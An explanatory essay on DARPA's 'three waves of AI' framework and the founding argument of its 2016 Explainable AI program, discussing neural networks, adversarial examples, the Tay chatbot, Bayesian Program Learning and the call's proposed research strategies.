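# DARPA's three waves of AI and the founding case for explainable AI

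## What does a reader need to know about DARPA and machine learning?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. In August 2016 it invited researchers to build machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions to the people who depend on them, and from 2017 to 2021 it funded this work through a program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). In the same period, DARPA's leaders described AI as three waves: rules that experts write by hand, then statistical learning from data, then a hoped-for third wave of systems that would build models of their surroundings and reason with them in new situations. Both ideas were part of AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing AI programs that DARPA announced in 2018.

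### How DARPA runs a program

DARPA mostly pays universities, companies and military laboratories, which it calls "performers", to do research under contract. In 2016 it had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who by DARPA's own count oversaw some 250 programs. Its budget for fiscal 2017 was $2.89 billion, according to DARPA (2017), or an average of a little under $12 million per program.

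A program manager typically comes from a university, a company or another part of government and stays for three to five years. DARPA (2016) described staff badges that prominently show the holder's departure date. Research topics come largely from these program managers. John Launchbury, then an office director, said, "Nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it." An office director may want work on a subject and not get it because no program manager will take it on.

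The manager has to persuade the office first and then an agency-wide council, and the director and deputy director make the final decision. The manager must also answer a standard list of questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, after a former director. They include what the manager is trying to do, stated without jargon; how people do it today and the limits of current practice; what is new in the approach; who cares; and what the midterm and final "exams" are. The 2016 call for explainable AI reads much like a set of answers to these questions, and its sponsors had already had to win support for the idea within DARPA.

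After approval, DARPA publishes a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call that sets goals and asks outsiders to propose methods. The announcement for explainable AI was *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The agency posted it on August 10, briefed possible bidders the next day, and gave them until November 1 to submit full proposals. It excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements" on existing practice.

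DARPA often funds several teams within one program to test different technical ideas, as Acquisition Talk's *DARPA's organization and approach to innovation* (2020) also describes. David Gunning, the program manager for XAI, said at the bidders' briefing that he expected eight to twelve teams to build systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one more team to study the psychology of explanation (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). The builders alone would cost between about $6 million and $24 million a year, which is ordinary for a DARPA program.

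Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the program had eleven development teams and a psychology team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Each development team had to build an explainable model, meaning a learned model whose decisions a person can come to understand, and an explanation interface that worked with the model to present explanations to the user. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

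The plan had two fixed phases. For 18 months from May 2017, each team would test its system on problems it chose. For the next 30 months, the evaluator would set common problems so that DARPA could compare approaches. DARPA programs have milestones like these throughout, and managers stop funding work when further results no longer seem worth the money. The agency expects some programs to fail. In its own account, Launchbury says, "If none of our programs fail, we're not stretching far enough." DARPA's funding of explainable AI is therefore good evidence that its leaders thought the problem was important, but rather weak evidence that they thought anyone could solve it.

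### The office and the people

DARPA had six technical offices in 2016. The Information Innovation Office (I2O), which issued the call, ran programs covering software, data, cybersecurity and much of the agency's work on AI. Launchbury had been its director since September 2015. He was a computer scientist who had worked on programming languages and had founded Galois, a company that applies mathematical methods to software security. He also gave the fullest account of the three waves, in a talk whose text appears in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*.

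Gunning worked under him. He arrived in December 2015 on loan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to DARPA's staff list, and this was his third tour at the agency. On an earlier tour, he managed the program that later led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. DARPA's *The AI Intermediary* (2018) describes him as trained in both computer science and psychology, which may have influenced XAI's unusual decision to fund a team of psychologists alongside the engineers.

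Arati Prabhakar was DARPA's director when the agency issued the call. She left in January 2017, and her deputy, Steven Walker, served as acting director until the Pentagon appointed him director that November. He was still director when DARPA announced AI Next.

Launchbury, an office director, described where the whole field was going, and Gunning, a program manager in his office, asked for money to work on one problem. Ideas at DARPA tend to start with program managers, so one can't assume that Gunning designed XAI to carry out Launchbury's scheme.

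### Rules, training and networks

In a rule-based system, experts write down what they know as rules, and a computer works out what the rules imply for a particular case. Launchbury's example was TurboTax, the American program for preparing tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the software applies them to one person's figures. Such a system can reason well about the facts it receives, but it can't gather them from a photograph, and it doesn't improve with experience.

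Some knowledge is hard to write down. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of someone who needs a large collection of pictures of refugees. Many such pictures show crowds, but so do pictures of football matches and nightclubs. People can tell them apart at a glance but would struggle to write down how they do it.

Machine learning avoids the difficulty by fitting a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to examples. In supervised learning, the most common method, researchers collect examples, such as pictures of animals, and label each with the right answer ("dog", "cat", "rabbit"). A training procedure then changes the numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs agree with the labels. Researchers hope the function will also label new pictures correctly, and it often does.

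A neural network is one kind of function to fit. It consists of layers of simple units, called nodes, and each link between nodes carries a number called a weight. A node multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its link, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming signals and the w's are the weights. For an image, the first layer takes in the brightness of each point, and the last layer has one node for each possible answer. The strongest final signal determines the network's answer. Training starts from random weights, so the first answers are useless. A procedure called backpropagation compares each answer with the correct label and works backward through the layers, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Launchbury spoke of repeating this step 50,000 or 100,000 times.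 He called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids" because they are layers of cells that do arithmetic on other cells. He also described the layers geometrically, with each one stretching and squashing the space in which the data lie until intertwined groups of points, such as pictures of his own face and his son's, separate cleanly.

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. A program, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the total reward over time. The policy may itself be a neural network. Explaining an agent's action involves more than explaining the label a program gives a photograph, because a drone's left turn might make sense only given where the drone will be twenty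 steps later.

DARPA's 2016 call covered two kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning. In the classification example, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts images, video and other data, and must decide which to pursue. In the reinforcement learning example, an operator reviews what a simulated autonomous aircraft did on a mission and decides which tasks to give it next.

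### Why a learned model is opaque

Suppose an analyst wants to pick out suspicious vehicles in overhead photographs of a supply depot. An expert might write this rule:

```
IF the vehicle is a truck
AND it is parked within 200 metres of the gate
THEN flag it
```

One morning the rule flags a bread delivery truck. The analyst can see which conditions the truck met and add an exception for bread deliveries.

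Suppose engineers train a neural network for the same job, using photographs that experts have marked "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Even a small grey photograph, 100 pixels wide and 100 high, contains 10,000 brightness values. If the first layer has 1,000 nodes and each node is linked to every pixel, that layer alone has 10 million weights. Given the photograph of the bread truck, the network outputs a single number, say 0.93, which is high enough to flag the truck.

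The analyst could print all 10 million weights and redo the arithmetic by hand, and she would get 0.93 again without learning why the model rated the truck suspicious. No single weight has to stand for "truck" or "near the gate". Whatever plays the role of these ideas may be spread across thousands of weights, which also affect the score of every other photograph. Perhaps most of the suspicious trucks in the training set stood on wet tarmac, and the wet tarmac raised the score, but she can't tell that from the score alone. This is what Gunning meant when he described machine-learning models to the bidders as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand".

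The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage. Somebody has to recognise the truck before the rule can apply, and experts can't write down how they do that. Real rule-based systems can also have thousands of interacting rules, which are much harder to follow than three lines. Networks, for their part, are not completely opaque. According to Defense Media Network, researchers found that the early layers of image networks respond to small features such as edges, and later ones to larger features such as eyes, noses and hubcaps. But an analyst who knows this still doesn't know why the network flagged the bread truck.

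### Two senses of "explain"

In one example from Launchbury's talk, a network classifies a picture as a cat and someone asks why. The only accurate answer is that "cat" had the highest calculated probability. Launchbury would have preferred to hear that the animal has ears, paws and fur. He wanted an account of the system's own decision, and a model that allows for such an account is *explainable*.

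Launchbury's other example was handwriting. A conventional network needs tens of thousands of samples to read digits well. He described an alternative that holds a model of how the hand moves across the page to form each digit. Given a new scrawl, the system compares how well the movements for a four and for a nine would account for it, and picks the better match. It can learn from one or two samples. Such an *explanatory* model gives an account of something in the world, in this case how people produce the marks.

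An explanatory model and an explanation of a decision differ in what would make them wrong. An explanatory model of handwriting is wrong if hands don't move the way it describes, while an explanation of a system's decision is wrong if the reasons it gives didn't lead to the decision. For example, if an explanation says a picture was labeled "cat" because the animal has fur, but the fur had no effect on the label, the explanation is wrong even if the cat does have fur.

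A system can explain its decisions without modelling how its subject works, or the reverse. A tool that highlights the parts of a photograph that raised the "cat" score shows the user something about the decision without any theory of cats. A weather simulation contains a great deal of explanatory physics, yet a forecaster may be unable to say why it put the storm over one town and not the next. The two also overlap. If a system reads a digit by comparing pen strokes, showing the user the strokes does much to explain why it answered "four". DARPA's 2016 call reflected this overlap by listing Bayesian Program Learning, a method that learns handwritten characters from single examples, among the possible routes to explainable models.

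The program's own goal, though, concerned decisions and the people who rely on them. Gunning and Aha defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. A system could meet that definition without an explanatory model of the world.

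## What did DARPA mean by three waves of AI?

Launchbury and Prabhakar both defined artificial intelligence as "a programmed ability to process information", and both divided that ability into four parts. Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as director, described them briefly. *Perceiving* means taking in "rich, complex and subtle information". *Learning* takes place within an environment, *abstracting* creates new meanings, and *reasoning* serves to plan and decide. Each wave has a different profile on these four abilities:

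| | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation (hoped for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | very weak | strong | through a model of its surroundings |
| Learning | none | strong, with a lot of data | from few examples |
| Abstracting | none | none to speak of | perhaps some |
| Reasoning | strong on narrow problems | minimal | with the same model |

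These ratings are judgements, and neither speaker described a test that would produce them. Abstraction is the vaguest of the four. In the talk that Technica Curiosa printed, Launchbury first described it as applying knowledge from one level at another, and later as carrying knowledge from one domain into another. Opus Research, a firm that follows the market for digital assistants, took abstraction to mean adapting to new situations and understanding context, which is nearly the definition of the third wave. A reader commenting on the blog post *DARPA three waves of AI* (2017) noticed that the agency's chart rated even the third wave "lukewarm" on abstraction.

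### Rules and the desert race

Launchbury's examples of first-wave systems included tax software, logistics programs, schedulers and chess programs. He didn't consider them obsolete. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a recent contest, programs built on first-wave methods had found vulnerabilities in computer code. He cited a race as evidence that such systems fail mainly when they have to deal with the natural world.

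In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the first driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile off-road course in the California desert. None finished, and the best got stuck after less than eight miles. According to Prabhakar, the vehicles followed their GPS waypoints very accurately but missed real obstacles or detected obstacles that weren't there. Launchbury gave the example of a dark shape in the distance, which might be a rock or a shadow. DARPA held the race again in 2005, and five vehicles finished a course that Defense Media Network describes as slightly shorter but more difficult.

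Launchbury credited the change to machine learning and to methods that handle information as probabilities. Probabilities help because they let a system combine evidence from several observations. Suppose one dark patch in ten is a rock and the rest are shadows, and a sensor reports a raised surface for 90% of rocks and 10% of shadows. After one such report, the chance of a rock rises from 10% to 50%. After a second, independent report, it rises to 90%. A rule that must answer "rock" or "shadow" at first sight can't accumulate evidence this way.

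The race wasn't a controlled experiment, because the teams had another year to work on everything else in their vehicles and DARPA changed the course. Accounts of what made the difference also vary. Prabhakar credited a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from sensor data, while Defense Media Network credits neural networks. Still, the 2004 vehicles navigated well and perceived badly, so better perception is the most likely reason for the improvement.

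The race also shows that people can draw the line between the waves in different places. *Three waves of AI* (2016), by a co-founder of the AI company Cogitai who had heard Launchbury speak, gives a personal version of the scheme. It puts hand-built probabilistic models in the first wave, because experts write them down, and reserves the second for systems that learn a well-defined task from data. Under that version, the 2005 vehicles count as second-wave because they learned the terrain, not because they used probabilities. The writer conceded that the boundaries were "perhaps not all that sharply defined".

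### How networks separate data

Prabhakar's examples of the second wave were image recognition, text analysis, Siri and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. She attributed the wave to better algorithms, more efficient processors, a large market, and the growth of data from 4,400 exabytes in 2013 to an expected 44,000 in 2020 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). DARPA used the same methods to watch computer networks for attacks and to share out radio frequencies. Launchbury also listed a ship that could spend a couple of months at sea without a person directing it. He said that engineers put a great deal of work into choosing a statistical model for each problem and training it on specific data, and he warned against the popular belief that computers simply "learn things".

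Launchbury explained why this works using an idea from geometry, the manifold hypothesis. A photograph with 10,000 brightness values corresponds to a single point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of one person's face, however, differ in only a few ways, such as the angle, the light and the expression, so they lie close together on a thin, curved sheet, which mathematicians call a manifold. Photographs of another person's face form another sheet, and the two may wind around each other.

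Launchbury illustrated this in two dimensions with a red curve and a blue curve coiled together in a spiral. No straight line can separate them at first, but after perhaps twenty layers of a neural network have stretched and squashed the plane, one can.

On this account, the network learns where to divide the space from examples that fill only a tiny part of it. It still gives an answer for any other point, but the data do little to constrain that answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring data, but its weakness appears at points that such data rarely reach.

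### The baby, the panda and the chatbot

Launchbury then turned to failures. A captioning system had described a picture of a baby with the words "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." He remarked that no human would say that. Prabhakar used the same picture and credited it to Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Next to it she put a sensible caption about a construction worker in an orange safety vest working on a road.

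The way the system worked makes the mistake less mysterious. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, trained networks on photographs for which people had written captions. Their largest collection had 123,000 photographs with five captions each. One network condenses the picture into a list of numbers. Another then produces the caption a word at a time, by estimating how likely each word in its vocabulary is, given the picture and the words so far:

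P(caption | picture) = P(word₁ | picture) × P(word₂ | picture, word₁) × …

Training raises the probability of the captions that people wrote. Karpathy and Li supplied the picture to the word-producing network only at the first step, which they found worked better than supplying it at every step. After "A young boy is holding a", the next word therefore depends on what remains of the picture in the network's internal state and on which words usually follow. If many boys in the training photographs hold baseball bats, "baseball bat" is a likely ending, and the procedure doesn't check whether a baby could hold one.

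The panda example is a different kind of failure because someone caused it on purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda". The network then labelled the result "gibbon" with 99% certainty, although the two pictures look identical to a person. The researchers changed each brightness value by at most 0.007, which on the network's scale was the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

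Their explanation starts with a classifier that just multiplies each brightness value by a weight and adds up the results. To raise the total as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε, one increases every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, then

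change in total = ε × m × n

With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the change is only 0.07 for a picture of 100 pixels, but 7 for a picture of 10,000 pixels, which can easily alter the answer. Each pixel still changes too little for anyone to see. For a neural network, the engineer uses backpropagation to calculate which way to move each pixel. Random noise has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

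The last failure Launchbury described was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and withdrew within about a day. Tay learned from the messages people sent it. Many people deliberately sent offensive ones, and it began to produce offensive messages too. Launchbury concluded that "skewed training data creates maladaptation", though he granted that Tay had been very successful at reflecting what it received.

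### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

Launchbury described second-wave systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." Suppose a network labels 10,000 photographs of vehicles and is right 99% of the time. That is good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but 100 labels are wrong, and an analyst looking at one truck doesn't know whether its label is one of them.

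Launchbury stressed how bizarre the second wave's errors are. People and rule-based programs also make mistakes, so doing well on average with some errors doesn't set the second wave apart. An analyst can learn that a colleague confuses similar trucks in poor light and check his work under those conditions, but someone who sees a baby captioned as a boy with a bat has no idea which picture will be captioned wrongly next.

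The system's own confidence score may not help either. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool one network, it misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though the test doesn't show that scores are equally misleading on ordinary pictures.

The phrase fits the baby example best. The panda example shows that an opponent can produce errors at will, rather than by occasional bad luck, which matters a great deal to a military user. Tay's behaviour changed steadily in the direction its users pushed it, so its problem wasn't unreliability in individual cases.

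### The cat and the pen strokes

From these failures Launchbury concluded that AI needed a third wave, based on what he called contextual adaptation. In Prabhakar's wording, engineers would create systems that "construct explanatory models for classes of real-world phenomena". These systems would also communicate naturally with people. Launchbury's two examples were the cat classifier that gives reasons, which is an explainable model, and the handwriting system, which is an explanatory one. He moves from the first to the second with the words "But we can go further", as though they were stages of the same thing.

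A list of ears, paws and fur might not give the classifier's real reasons for identifying a cat, and *DARPA three waves of AI* points out that people's explanations have the same limitation. When people are asked how they recognised a cat, they will mention its fur and shape, but they can't report the early processing in their visual cortex that led to the judgement.

Another objection is that people may be unable to follow some good decisions. Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI*, a critical blog post, gives the example of computer-discovered chess strategies that clearly work but whose conditions are too complicated for anyone to grasp intuitively. Restricting machines to reasons that people understand might rule out such strategies. That is a real drawback for a chess program, though an analyst who must answer for a decision may think it worth accepting.

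Launchbury didn't name the handwriting system, but his description closely matches Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. BPL represents a written character as a small program for drawing it. The program joins basic pen movements from a library into strokes and specifies how the strokes connect, for example that one starts at the end of another. Each run produces a slightly different drawing, much as a person writes the same letter a little differently each time.

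To recognise a character, the system works backward from the picture to the drawing programs that could have produced it. In its simplest form the comparison uses Bayes' rule:

P(character | picture) ∝ P(picture | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model gives a scrawl a probability of 0.002 if the writer was drawing a four and 0.0005 if the writer was drawing a nine. If fours and nines are equally common, there is an 80% probability that the scrawl is a four. An ordinary network estimates the probability that a scrawl is a four directly, without representing how anyone draws one.

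Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed how well this works. Their test uses handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The system or person sees one picture of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 pictures from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong in at most 4.5% of trials; they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. The systems' error rates depended on how many other alphabets they had trained on beforehand:

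| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Simple image network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Network trained specifically for one-example tests | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

So a model of drawing lets a machine learn a new character from one example about as well as people do. The result is stronger because BPL can also draw new examples of a character. Judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

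Launchbury's comparison of one or two examples with 50,000 or 100,000 is less fair than it sounds. MNIST, a standard collection for training networks to read digits, has 60,000 pictures, or about 6,000 for each digit. BPL needs only one or two examples of each new character, but only after it has learned about drawing from other characters. It first trained on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, using recordings of the pen movements as well as the finished pictures. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how this training gave BPL its library of strokes and its estimates of how strokes start and connect. The comparison with people still holds, because a child who learns a letter from one example also has earlier experience of drawing.

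BPL's designers also built in some of the structure that makes it generalise well, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* (2017), a reply to that paper, treats BPL's greater reliance on built-in knowledge as the main difference between models like it and neural networks, which take longer to train because they learn from scratch. Launchbury hoped that third-wave systems would learn for themselves how to structure their models. BPL does so only in part, and writing characters is an unusually easy case because people already know how pens work.

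Networks could also catch up on the classification test when given extra training data. Lake and colleagues report that one network reached an error rate of 1.5% after its developers rotated the training characters to create four times as many and distorted the pictures at random. They objected that most people know only a few alphabets, so this no longer resembles human learning. That objection matters more for a theory of the mind than for a military user who needs a system that reads well, unless the user has very little data. On the version of the test without the extra data, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reported that BPL had held the best result.

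DARPA's own programs show that a system can produce an explanatory model without being explainable itself, or be explainable without containing an explanatory model. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* describes a program called Big Mechanism, which was to read papers in cell biology, extract fragments of causal knowledge, and assemble them into a model of how a cell responds when something disturbs it. The resulting model explains how cells behave, but it needn't explain why the software read a particular sentence the way it did. XAI aimed to explain the software's decisions. One of its approaches, model induction, treats any existing model as a black box and infers a simpler, understandable model of its behaviour. An analyst might learn from this why a network labelled an image "cat", but the network itself would be unchanged, so it would need as many examples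 as before and the panda trick would still work on it.

DARPA's presentations did little to distinguish AI that can explain its own decisions from AI that builds explanatory models of the world. Prabhakar listed explainable AI and "automatic whole-system causal models" side by side as third-wave technologies. Opus Research treated the two as the same thing. It quoted DARPA's phrase about explanatory models of real-world phenomena, then told readers this meant systems that comprehend why they make certain decisions.

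### Do odd failures call for models of context?

Launchbury moved quickly through the most important step in his argument for the third wave. After describing the baby, the panda and Tay, he said that these challenges "tell us we need to move beyond the simple kinds of calculations" in neural networks, and in the next sentence he named the third wave as the answer. Strange failures are a reason to want a better system, but showing that the better system must contain a model of its surroundings takes a further argument.

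Lake, Ullman and colleagues had made such an argument in April 2016. They distinguished pattern recognition, which aims at prediction, from model-building, which aims at explanation, and argued that human thought is fundamentally model-building. Their evidence included captions from Karpathy's software, such as "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". They found that the network often gets the main objects right but misses the forces at work, the people's mental states, or what is causing what. They concluded that it "does not build the right causal model of the data".

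This example is better evidence than the baby example. A system that recognises every object and still misses what is happening seems to lack knowledge of how objects and people behave, which more accurate object recognition wouldn't supply. In the baby example, the system reported a baseball bat that wasn't there, and better recognition might have prevented that mistake. A model of what babies can hold would also have caught it, so the example is consistent with Launchbury's conclusion but doesn't establish it.

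The panda example supports him less. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the error to simple arithmetic in spaces with many dimensions, and they showed that shallow classifiers, which are far simpler than deep networks, have the same weakness. They also found a partial remedy within the second wave. Training a network on altered pictures as well as normal ones cut its error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, without giving it any more knowledge of context. When the network still misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was 81.4%.

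Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation may be wrong, because it assumes that a network behaves like a simple weighted sum between a picture and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the picture and the copy lie in different linear regions, with more bends in the network's response between them than in a random direction. Even if Goodfellow and colleagues were wrong about the cause, that doesn't show that the cause was missing context. Launchbury's best support is their remark that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the right answers. A system that judged a panda by its anatomy should be hard to fool with invisible specks. But Launchbury didn't show this for a working system in his talk, and a program that infers anatomy from pixels could itself be open to attack.

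The obvious remedy for Tay was to control the data it learned from. Launchbury likewise said that one must be very cautious about the data such systems get. A chatbot with a good model of its situation might have recognized that its users were baiting it, but building a filter is a much smaller project than modeling human motives.

DARPA nonetheless continued to claim that third-wave methods would deal with these problems. Its page for a later program, *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate*, describes third-wave technologies as robust to sparse data and deliberate deception through "generative contextual and explanatory models". BPL is decent evidence for the claim about sparse data, but robustness to deception was still a research goal.

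### Combining the waves and renaming them

DARPA's speakers explicitly denied that each kind of AI replaces the one before it, although the word "wave" suggests that it does. Launchbury called handcrafted knowledge "still hot" and still important, and Prabhakar said the first wave was still advancing and solving hard problems. Launchbury said neither of the first two waves would be enough alone, and he wanted to bring them together. Defense Media Network likewise reports DARPA's view that the next wave will combine techniques from both. BPL is a small example of this combination, since its designers wrote down part of its knowledge and it learned the rest from data.

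This makes the third wave sound more like a plan to join two existing things than a discovery. Conscious Entities calls the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because it reduces a long and contentious history to a simple sequence and leaves out the dead ends. After two waves, a third seems bound to come, so people ask when it will arrive instead of whether it will. The criticism is fair about the history. Launchbury did warn that "there's a whole lot of work to be done", but he also spoke of "seeing the advent" of the third wave, although his one working example was a system that read handwritten characters.

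Later speakers gave the waves shorter names. Gunning's slides label them "describe", "predict" and "explain". DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, used "describe", "recognize" and "explain" in his slides (Highnam, 2018), and changed the third wave's name from "contextual adaptation" to "contextual reasoning". He dated handcrafted knowledge from the 1960s to the 1980s and machine learning from the 1990s to the present, and labelled the third wave "emerging". The dates make the waves look more like successive eras than Launchbury had intended. The next year, Highnam told reporters that DARPA hadn't completed the second wave and was now moving towards "explain", according to *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019), a news report reprinted by DSIAC, a Defense Department centre.

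The catchy label "explain" can mean a model that explains the world or a system that explains itself, and it makes the XAI program look like the whole of the third wave. Highnam was more careful in writing. His *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, describes the third wave as machines that "reason in context" and treats XAI as one program among several. In it, he mainly criticizes second-wave systems for the cost of collecting and labeling their training data. He discusses attacks on machine learning under a separate heading from the next generation of AI, and he expects "the real breakthrough" to come from common sense.

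## What did the 2016 call for explainable AI argue and ask for?

Gunning's argument for explainable AI takes up four paragraphs of a call that runs to about 50 pages. Most of the rest is instructions for bidders. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Machine learning has succeeded dramatically and has given AI many new capabilities.
2. Further progress will lead to systems that perceive, learn, decide and act on their own.
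3. These systems will be of limited use as long as they can't explain their decisions and actions to the people using them.
4. The Defense Department faces challenges that demand more intelligent and autonomous systems.
5. So the department needs AI that can explain itself, if users are to understand it, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively.

The success of machine learning was hard to dispute in 2016. At the bidders' briefing, Gunning illustrated it with AlphaGo and with Watson, IBM's question-answering system. He presented the arrival of autonomous systems as a forecast, and didn't say in these paragraphs which military challenges demanded them. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the program's web page in October 2016, makes almost the same argument and identifies "future warfighters" as the people who need the explanations.

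The argument depends most on premise 3, but Gunning offered no experiment or field report to support it. The only works he cited in these paragraphs are about older systems that could explain themselves. The premise isn't obviously true, because people rely on many things they don't understand if those things have a good record. Most patients take drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that the drugs were effective. A military user might rely on an opaque system that had done well in tests for the same reason.

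The best answer to this objection comes later in the call, where Gunning discusses autonomous vehicles. Field conditions often differ from the design specifications, and people will want to use the vehicles for missions that nobody planned. Test results are a poor guide to a mission unlike any of the tests, and an operator who knows why the vehicle acts as it does can probably better predict what it will do. This supports a narrower claim than premise 3, namely that explanations matter most when a system is used in conditions the tests didn't cover. A network that sorts the same kind of photographs every day might need only a good record, though Gunning pointed out that even there the data can drift over time, and the analyst has to notice when it does.

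### Why success made the problem worse

Gunning also wrote, "The problem of explainability is, to some extent, the result of AI's success." In his account, early AI systems applied logic to symbols that people could more or less read. They could keep a trace of their steps, which engineers could turn into an explanation. But these systems were too expensive to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world. Researchers then turned to methods that build their own internal representations from data, which worked much better but left no trace that a person could read.

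Gunning listed random forests as well as neural networks. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about a case, and a person can follow the answers to the result. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. It is usually more accurate than one tree, but nobody can follow several hundred votes as a single line of reasoning.

Gunning assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability across machine learning, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees more explainable but less accurate. At the briefing, he charted this tension with explainability on an axis he marked "notional", so the chart illustrates his assumption but isn't evidence for it.

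AI's success meant that many more people had to work with systems they couldn't understand, though it didn't make any system harder to understand. Gunning and Aha report that research on explainability grew as the use of opaque models increased.

### Six questions from a user

At the briefing, Gunning showed a user putting six questions to a machine-learning system. The user wants to know:

- why the system did what it did
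- why it didn't do something else
- in which cases it succeeds
- in which cases it fails
- when to trust it
- how to correct its errors

Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. For the network that gave a bread truck at a supply depot a score of 0.93 and flagged it as suspicious, an answer to "Why did you do that?" might be that wet tarmac raised the score. "Why not something else?" calls for a comparison, for example that the same truck on dry tarmac would have scored too low to be flagged. But "When do you fail?" is about every photograph the network might receive, so an explanation of one photograph can't answer it. The analyst could perhaps work out an answer from many explanations. The engineers could also give her test results for rain, snow and darkness, which would help a great deal but wouldn't explain any decision.

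Gunning's later slides have the same weakness. On one of them, today's system outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93. Tomorrow's system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows another feature as a picture. These features reasonably explain why the system identified a cat. But the slide also depicts the user as knowing when the system will succeed and when it will fail, and a list of one cat's features doesn't provide that information.

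Gunning promised least on the last question, "How do I correct an error?" On his slides, the user who asks it ends up with "I know why you erred", which is useful but doesn't explain how to correct the error. In the call, he wrote that explanations would "perhaps" convey how to correct mistakes, and that most machine-learning techniques of the time couldn't do this.

### Three ways to make a model explainable

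Gunning divided the research into three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the interface that presents the explanations, and understanding people's psychological needs from an explanation. He described three strategies for the models, and bidders could combine them or propose something completely different.

**Deep explanation** means changing deep learning so that a network learns features people can recognise, or learns to generate explanations. Gunning thought engineers might keep explanation in mind when making choices such as the training data, the arrangement of layers and the measure of error that training reduces. He also suggested training a second network to explain the first, citing work by Hendricks and colleagues (2016). The second network would learn to produce explanations much as captioning systems learn to produce captions, so nobody would need to find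 out which parts of the first network respond to features such as fur or whiskers.

That convenience carries a risk, because the second network could produce a sentence that suits the label "cat" but has little to do with how the first network arrived at it. The captioning system that described a baby as holding a baseball bat similarly produced a likely but false sentence.

Another form of deep explanation avoids some of this risk by looking inside the network. Gunning and Aha describe a team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, that matched individual nodes to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those nodes are active, the system can output "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The explanation is correct if those nodes contributed to the answer, and engineers can check whether they did.

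**Interpretable models** are models with a structure that people can follow from the start. One of Gunning's examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) used to predict strokes. The model is a list of if-then rules, but a program chooses the rules by fitting them to data, where an expert would have written them by hand. An invented list for the supply depot might look like this:

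```
IF a bread company's sign is visible       THEN 2% suspicious
ELSE IF parked near the gate after dark    THEN 70% suspicious
ELSE                                            10% suspicious
```

The analyst can read the model itself, so she doesn't have to rely on a separate explanation that might be wrong about how it reached its answer. But something still has to find the sign and the gate in the photograph, and if a neural network does that, the hardest part of the task is as opaque as before. Gunning accepted that the performance of interpretable models, among which he included Bayesian Program Learning, might be "less than optimal", but he wanted to fund them anyway.

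**Model induction** leaves the original model unchanged and infers a simpler one from its behaviour. Gunning cited a system by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) that infers explanations from a model's inputs and outputs.

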